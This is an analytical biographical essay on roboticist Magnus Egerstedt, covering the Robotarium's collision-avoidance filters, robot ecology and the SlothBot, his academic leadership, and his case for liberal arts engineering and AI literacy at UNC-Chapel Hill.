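Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt (2019), in *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed*, reported that errors such as wheel slip and lost radio messages could still lead to collisions, and that a person had to flag the affected experiments so that they could run again. They proposed planning for the worst error in a given set. If the robot's real velocity can differ from the command by up to 0.05 metres per second, the filter has to limit the command to −0.15 instead of −0.2. When the set of possible errors has finitely many corners, the filter only has to check the corners, which keeps the calculation fast enough for live use.

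The stronger guarantee holds only if the real errors stay within the set. Emam, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation*, therefore estimated the errors from the robots' recorded motion and tested this approach in two Robotarium experiments. Wilson, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021), in *The Robotarium*, reported that over a year in which the laboratory ran autonomously, about 26 of 3,402 remote experiments (0.76 per cent) failed and needed human intervention. That figure covers failures of every kind, and the team had also introduced a new robot and new server software, so it does not isolate the filter's effect.

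### Users and running costs

Egerstedt recalled that almost nobody used the Robotarium at first. He called friends to ask for programs, and Jorge Cortés of the University of California, San Diego, became the first user. Submissions picked up after about six months, and many of the early ones broke robots. Pickem and colleagues had already described the collision filter on the prototype, although Egerstedt presented it in his talk as the answer to this damage.

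Published figures for the laboratory's use count different things:

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | More than 100 | Research groups that had used the tabletop version | Maderer |
| September 2020 | About 1,200 | Registered users, 40 per cent of whom had never run an experiment | Egerstedt, talk |
| October 2020 | More than 1,000 | Research laboratories | Egerstedt, curriculum vitae |
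| April 2021 | 3,402 | Remote experiments submitted in about a year | Wilson and colleagues |
| November 2025 | More than 7,000 | Users | UNC-Chapel Hill |

The two figures from autumn 2020 are hard to reconcile. Egerstedt said in the talk that as many as ten members of a team might sign up while only one submitted programs, so 1,200 accounts are unlikely to represent 1,000 laboratories. The figure in the curriculum vitae is probably for users rather than laboratories. The number of experiments is a better measure of activity. The team told the robotics website Robohub, in an article published after the 2017 award, that the Robotarium ran one or two experiments a day, while the count from Wilson and colleagues averages about nine. Egerstedt also said that by 2020 researchers outside his group had published more than 100 peer-reviewed papers with Robotarium experiments, which is the strongest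 evidence that the laboratory served research as well as teaching.

UNC-Chapel Hill also wrote that users work with "hundreds" of robots. The laboratory had nearly 100 when it opened, and *A Survey on Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) gives a maximum of 20 per experiment.

When Georgia Tech sent its staff home in March 2020, it kept the Robotarium open as a critical activity, and usage rose as researchers elsewhere lost access to their own laboratories. Funding remained difficult because the founding grants paid for equipment but not maintenance, and Egerstedt wanted to keep the service free for academics. That year he was covering its costs by including the Robotarium in his other grant proposals, which he said was not a long-term solution. He planned to charge companies that used it for profit.

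### Teaching

Egerstedt compared the Robotarium's open access to that of massive open online courses. He had taught one himself, "Control of Mobile Robots", which started on Coursera in 2013. Over 40,000 people took part in the first run, according to KTH's *Magnus Egerstedt is the Alumnus of the Year*, which also calls him the first Swede to teach such a course. Total enrolment had passed 150,000 by 2018, according to Georgia Tech's *Magnus Egerstedt Named School Chair*, and his curriculum vitae gives more than 250,000 by October 2020. These figures count sign-ups, and many people who enrol in free online courses never finish them.

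On campus he taught courses ranging from introductory computer engineering to nonlinear control. In spring 2013 he "flipped" his course on embedded and hybrid control, so that students studied the lectures beforehand and worked on problems in class. Students had rated the course 4.3 out of 5 in 2003, the lowest rating in his curriculum vitae, where most of the others are 4.8 or higher.

He won the school's award for outstanding senior teachers in 2013 and Georgia Tech's awards for professional education and for supervising doctoral theses in 2015. The American Automatic Control Council gave him its John R. Ragazzini Education Award the same year. By October 2020, he counted 37 doctoral graduates, some of whom he had supervised jointly with colleagues. Several, including Daniel Pickem, Li Wang and Paul Glotfelter, had worked on the Robotarium.

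### Running IRIM and the School of Electrical and Computer Engineering

IRIM's history also counts against UNC-Chapel Hill's description of Egerstedt as a co-founder. Georgia Tech's *Egerstedt Named New Executive Dir. of the Institute for Robotics* dates the institute's launch to autumn 2013, traces it to seven years of work at an earlier campus robotics centre, and names Henrik Christensen as the founding executive director. Egerstedt took over in 2016, after an internal search, when Christensen left for San Diego. But he was already a robotics professor at Georgia Tech in 2013 and may well have helped to set up the institute.

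Egerstedt reports that IRIM had more than 30 tenure-track and 50 research faculty in the 2017 fiscal year, with over $30 million in sponsored research. That was his first year in charge, so the figures mostly describe what he inherited. He organised round tables on robotics in Washington, and the institute's annual robotics week brought more than 1,000 high-school students to campus. He lists a robotics doctoral programme with over 70 students among the institute's major initiatives, but does not say whether he started it.

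ECE was much larger. When Georgia Tech appointed him chair in 2018, it reported that the school had 110 faculty members, more than 2,500 students and, in the 2017 fiscal year, $53.5 million in research grants and contracts. For the 2020 fiscal year, he reported 108 tenure-track faculty, 73 research faculty, more than 2,500 students and $55 million in sponsored research, out of annual spending of $93 million. The school therefore stayed about the same size under him, and the main changes he listed were to its teaching. In September 2018 he opened a 15,000-square-foot workshop where students build electronic devices, but he had become chair only a month earlier, so most of the preparation must have come before him. The school relaunched its professional master's degree in 2019. In autumn 2020 it introduced a simpler undergraduate curriculum in which students assemble their degrees from "threads",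 which fit his support for flexible degree programmes.

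## Irvine, Chapel Hill and his public statements on AI

### The Irvine deanship

When Egerstedt took over UC Irvine's Samueli School of Engineering in July 2021, he told the school that he wanted to recruit "the best and most diverse" people and have them work together on large, risky projects. For students, he wanted better workshops, more undergraduate research and more help with starting companies and going abroad. He added that he would listen to the school first.

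The programme became Engineering+, which links engineering with other fields. In the dean's report from UC Irvine (2023), Egerstedt called it the overarching theme of the school's strategic plan. Susan and Henry Samueli gave $50 million for three Engineering+ institutes, which cover health, society and the environment. According to Philanthropy News Digest, the gift also paid for an Office of Inreach, which supports undergraduates' well-being, academic success and careers.

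Egerstedt's letter in the report shows that he led and promoted Engineering+, but not that he devised it. The donors had also supported the school before he arrived. It already had Henry Samueli's name, and UC Irvine lists a $20 million naming gift among the couple's earlier donations. The word "inreach" may be Egerstedt's contribution, since he used it in the title of a June 2023 column for the Control Systems Society (CSS).

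Government Technology quoted his prediction that Engineering+ would be "a model for universities worldwide". The programme has outlasted his deanship. On 2 March 2026, his first day at Chapel Hill, UC Irvine posted news of an Engineering+ Sustainability Institute that would focus on critical materials. The gift and the new institutes don't show whether the school's research or teaching improved under him.

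### Robot ecology and the SlothBot

Egerstedt's own part is clearer in the laboratory he ran at Irvine, where he continued his Atlanta research on robot ecology. This approach designs robots as organisms tied to their environment, with survival as the first requirement. In UC Irvine's 2021 podcast *Taking It Easy*, he traced it to a family trip to Costa Rica five or six years earlier, when he could not understand how sloths stay alive. He read that slow animals save energy and are hard to spot for birds of prey, which detect motion. After 20 years of trying to make robots faster and more agile, he began to wonder what a very slow one could do. He had also worked with autonomous tractors in Illinois, and a robot that spends a growing season in a cornfield can move almost as slowly as the plants grow.

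The result was the SlothBot, which hangs from a cable under the trees. When its battery runs low, it moves along the cable to a sunny spot, recharges and goes back. At the Atlanta Botanical Garden it carried cameras and measured humidity, pressure, light and carbon dioxide. When the pandemic began, the team was preparing to send it to Ecuador to find out what pollinates a particular orchid. Egerstedt counted it as a success that squirrels sat on the robot and that a hawk nesting nearby eventually ignored it. These are his own anecdotes and don't establish how the robot affected other animals, but they fit his aim of building a robot that does not act as an invasive species.

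### Survival and best performance

Engineers usually express a robot's task as a quantity, such as time, and look for the behaviour that minimizes it. Egerstedt's example is a self-driving car that has to reach a stop sign as fast as possible. The quickest way is to accelerate until the last second and then brake, so a small error would leave the car in the middle of the intersection.

The same thing can happen to a robot that must recharge. Suppose a solar-powered robot charges in a sunny spot and watches an orchid 30 metres away in the shade. Its battery holds 100 units, and it uses 1 unit per metre when driving and half a unit per minute when watching. It reaches the orchid with 70 units and needs 30 to get back. To watch for as long as possible, it should use the other 40 units to watch for 80 minutes, then arrive in the sun with an empty battery. If driving back takes 10 per cent more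 energy than expected, perhaps because the cable is wet, the robot stops 2.7 metres short, in the shade, and cannot recharge.

A designer who puts survival first could require enough charge for a return trip that costs 50 per cent more than expected. If E is the charge and d the distance to the sun, the condition is

h = E − 1.5d ≥ 0

Here h is a control barrier function, which the Robotarium uses to prevent collisions. The robot has to leave the orchid when its charge falls to 45 units. It watches for only 50 minutes, but it gets back with 12 units left even if the cable is wet.

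On any one trip, the first design gets more done unless something goes wrong, but over a long deployment the cautious one can do more. If the first robot strands itself once in 100 trips on average and the cautious one once in 1,000, the first will watch for about 8,000 minutes before it is lost and the cautious one for about 50,000.

Egerstedt distinguishes survival from what he calls survivability. A robot 30 metres from the sun with 20 units of charge left is still running but can no longer get back. Survivability means never entering such a state. In the example, the condition on h ensures this as long as the return trip uses no more charge than the allowance.

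*Robot ecology* (2018), a journal paper, combined several conditions of this kind using the logical operators "and" and "or". For instance, a robot with two sunny spots needs enough charge to reach either one, so the designer can calculate h for each spot and use the larger value. If the robot must also avoid obstacles, the designer takes the smaller of the energy and obstacle values, which is non-negative only when both are. In his book *Robot Ecology* (2021), Egerstedt combined this mathematics with principles from ecology and a detailed account of the SlothBot's design. He wrote the first half for readers as young as high-school students and the second for graduate students in robotics.

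He said in the podcast that acting optimally is "almost completely irrelevant" to surviving. But a designer could make an optimising robot cautious by attaching a large penalty to getting stranded. A valuable enough observation could still outweigh that penalty, whereas a constraint rules out the risk whatever the reward. Egerstedt's own method also uses optimisation, because a barrier-function filter selects the permitted command closest to the one the task calls for. He ranks survival above performance, but the robot still does its task as well as it can within that limit.

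### The Irvine laboratory and a prediction

In 2021 Egerstedt planned to put a SlothBot on the beach at Crystal Cove, near Irvine. California has no wild sloths, so after he saw a raccoon digging through a beach rubbish bin, the team built a RaccoonBot instead. By 2025, according to UC Irvine's *Inspirations from Nature* (2025), it hung from a wire near the entrance to Crystal Cove State Park and measured the local climate. The laboratory's next project was an OtterBot that would travel up and down a wire in the ocean at Dana Point.

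The group also tests what it calls altruistic robots, whose rules account for a neighbour's task as well as their own. When two of them are about to collide, they pause and yield instead of backing away. This could help with the stand-offs that a collision filter alone can cause, such as two robots stopping face to face. In another project, robots map an area together, and one may risk running out of battery to gather information for another. This relaxes the rule that a robot's survival comes first, since the team may gain from losing one member. Diana Morales, a doctoral student in the group, said that robots "can go a lot further" if they help each other, but UC Irvine gave no measurements.

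In an interview with UNC-Chapel Hill for his arrival there in March 2026, Egerstedt said he expected robot ecology to become its own scientific field in about ten years. He described it as something he had started recently, although the journal paper with that name was already eight years old. He did not say what would count as a field, nor did he mention reasonable signs of one, such as journals, conferences and courses run by people outside his circle.

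Demand for such robots may well grow. Egerstedt expects robots to move increasingly into farms, homes, hospitals and natural environments and to work there for longer, according to the University of Melbourne's *Robots in the wild*. But engineers could build them without treating robot ecology as a separate science.

### Provost at Chapel Hill

Egerstedt became provost after his predecessor, Chris Clemens, had split with the university's trustees, resigned and filed a lawsuit against them, which was dismissed. Jim Dean, a former provost, came out of retirement to fill in. Chapelboro (2026) reported that when Egerstedt met the trustees in March 2026, he told them that he did not want to "re-litigate the past" and hoped people would call him "the cool provost". A few days later, in *more signal, less noise*, he used a term from electrical engineering to complain that universities had too much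 noise and too little signal. He wanted to draw attention back to research and teaching.

His stated priorities were AI, engineering and enrolment growth. He also asked people to judge him by how much time his improvements to the university's processes freed up for staff, faculty and students.

Egerstedt told UNC-Chapel Hill that the university had to keep up with North Carolina's population growth and need for workers, but could not add students without adding instructors. He saw room for expansion at Carolina North, a 228-acre site less than two miles from the main campus. The university has committed to more than 2,200 student beds there and aims to have a master plan by the end of summer 2027. The project was under way before he arrived. McConnell (2026) reported in *Enrollment Growth, Legislative Relationships and The Alumni Center* that the trustees reviewed enrolment growth figures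 in September 2026.

Work on AI has moved fastest. In June 2026 Saif Khairat, a professor of nursing who specialises in digital health, became chief AI officer and vice provost for AI. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Saif Khairat to serve as chief AI officer* describes the post as a secondary appointment in which he helps develop a strategy and connects AI projects across the university. In July Egerstedt announced that, from that autumn, all incoming students would take AI literacy modules several times early in their studies. He calls this "learning to read", and uses "reading to learn" for courses in which students use AI within a subject such as law or healthcare. He said such courses already existed across the university.

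The chancellor, Lee Roberts, had also embraced AI, so Egerstedt did not start this push alone. On 11 and 12 November 2026 the trustees heard from the university's AI leaders about their efforts on campus. McConnell (2026), in *AI Emphasis, Fee Increases and Grad Student Experience*, wrote that the university's way of working AI into the curriculum was "still unfolding". The appointment and the modules are documented, but they are too recent to show what students have learned.

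Engineering was at an earlier stage. In March, Egerstedt described it as an addition to existing strengths in health, data science, environmental science, physics and chemistry. In July he said he wanted a new discipline to take off at Chapel Hill "over the next few years". He did not name a degree, a budget or a starting date.

### The case for liberal arts engineering

The new discipline is liberal arts engineering, Egerstedt's name for engineering and AI education grounded in the liberal arts and humanities. Egerstedt, in *What is liberal arts engineering?*, a column dated 13 July 2026, argued for it in four steps:

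1. AI is a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine, electricity or the internet.
2. Its effects are therefore vast and hard to predict.
3. Nobody knows exactly which skills people will need in an economy shaped by AI.
4. Students therefore need judgment under uncertainty, which the liberal arts teach.

Economists call a technology "general-purpose" if it spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Egerstedt supported the claim that AI is such a technology mainly by citing how quickly people adopted ChatGPT. He said it gained tens of millions of users in days, but OpenAI announced one million after five days, and analysts estimated that it took about two months to reach 100 million. Fast adoption is also weak evidence, because a video game can spread quickly without changing how other industries work. The uses of AI that he listed in medicine,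 computer science and law support the claim better.

For the second step, he gave the example of skyscrapers, which need lifts, and said that lifts could not exist without electricity. That is historically wrong, because steam-powered passenger lifts were running in New York in the 1850s, although electricity did make much taller buildings practical. The example still illustrates his point that a technology's largest effects can come through other inventions that few people foresee. But some effects are easier to predict than what cities will look like in 50 years, because a university can see which tasks AI already does well.

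The third step is plausible because Egerstedt limited it to "precise" skills. His own policy of requiring every new student to learn about AI assumes that some broader skills will stay useful. In the March interview he had said that solid foundations in a subject, problem-solving and creativity would "future-proof" students, with some prompt engineering (the skill of giving AI systems effective instructions) on top. If the future of work is as uncertain as he says, the value of judgment and creativity is uncertain too, because AI may get better at both. The usual reply, that general abilities are a safer bet than narrow ones, holds only if people can transfer those abilities to unfamiliar problems.

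The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, for which Egerstedt offered no evidence. He wrote that students need to "see around corners" and act on limited and contradictory information, and that this is what the liberal arts are about. Some research supports him. In *Academically Adrift* (2011), the sociologists Richard Arum and Josipa Roksa followed more than 2,300 students at 24 American colleges and found that liberal arts students improved more on a test of critical thinking, reasoning and writing than students in fields such as business and education. However, the liberal arts subjects included science and mathematics. Students had also chosen their own subjects, so the courses may not explain the whole difference.

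In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared experts' forecasts with what later happened. He found that their field and qualifications made very little difference to their accuracy. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big theory. This supports the breadth that Egerstedt wants, but it gives no reason to think that a particular set of courses produces it.

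Even if all four steps hold, they do not show that a new discipline is needed, because engineering students could take existing courses in history or philosophy. Egerstedt wants the liberal arts fully integrated with technical training. Comparing students on an integrated programme with students who combine existing courses would test whether integration adds anything.

### Robot safety and extreme risks from AI

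Egerstedt's statements about robot safety concern physical failures such as collisions, empty batteries and harm to the surrounding environment. In the 2021 podcast he said that for a robot on Mars or in a forest, avoiding catastrophic events matters much more than performing optimally. The catastrophes he meant were the end of a mission or a car stopping in the middle of an intersection. His methods work only if engineers can write down which states are safe and how the machine moves. They can do this for a robot's distance from a wall, but nobody has a comparable formula for whether a chatbot's advice is harmful.

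In the same UC Irvine podcast, while explaining why he had moved to Irvine, he joked that one of the big questions for engineers was how people can live alongside AI and robots without turning into "batteries in the matrix", a reference to the film in which machines use humans as a source of power. In the July 2026 column, he wrote about education and professional life, and said that people should use AI to serve humanity instead of letting technology dictate how they live and work. He did not discuss there whether AI could cause a global catastrophe or escape human control.

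As president of the CSS, Egerstedt wrote or co-wrote 12 columns for its magazine in 2023 and 2024, on subjects from peer review to the society's planning. *The Global Control Community* (Egerstedt and Ringwood, 2024) begins with a chance meeting between the two men at a university in Argentina. The August 2024 column, "Survival Rather Than Optimality: Lessons From Ecology", is named after the central contrast in robot ecology.

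Two of the titles mention AI or chatbots: "Controls in the Age of AI?" (August 2023) and "Chatbots as Tools or Existential Threats" (February 2024). The IEEE Control Systems Society's public archive of these columns, *President's Message* (2026), lists only their titles. The February title gives two views of chatbots without indicating which he favours, so it is not evidence of his position on extreme risks.
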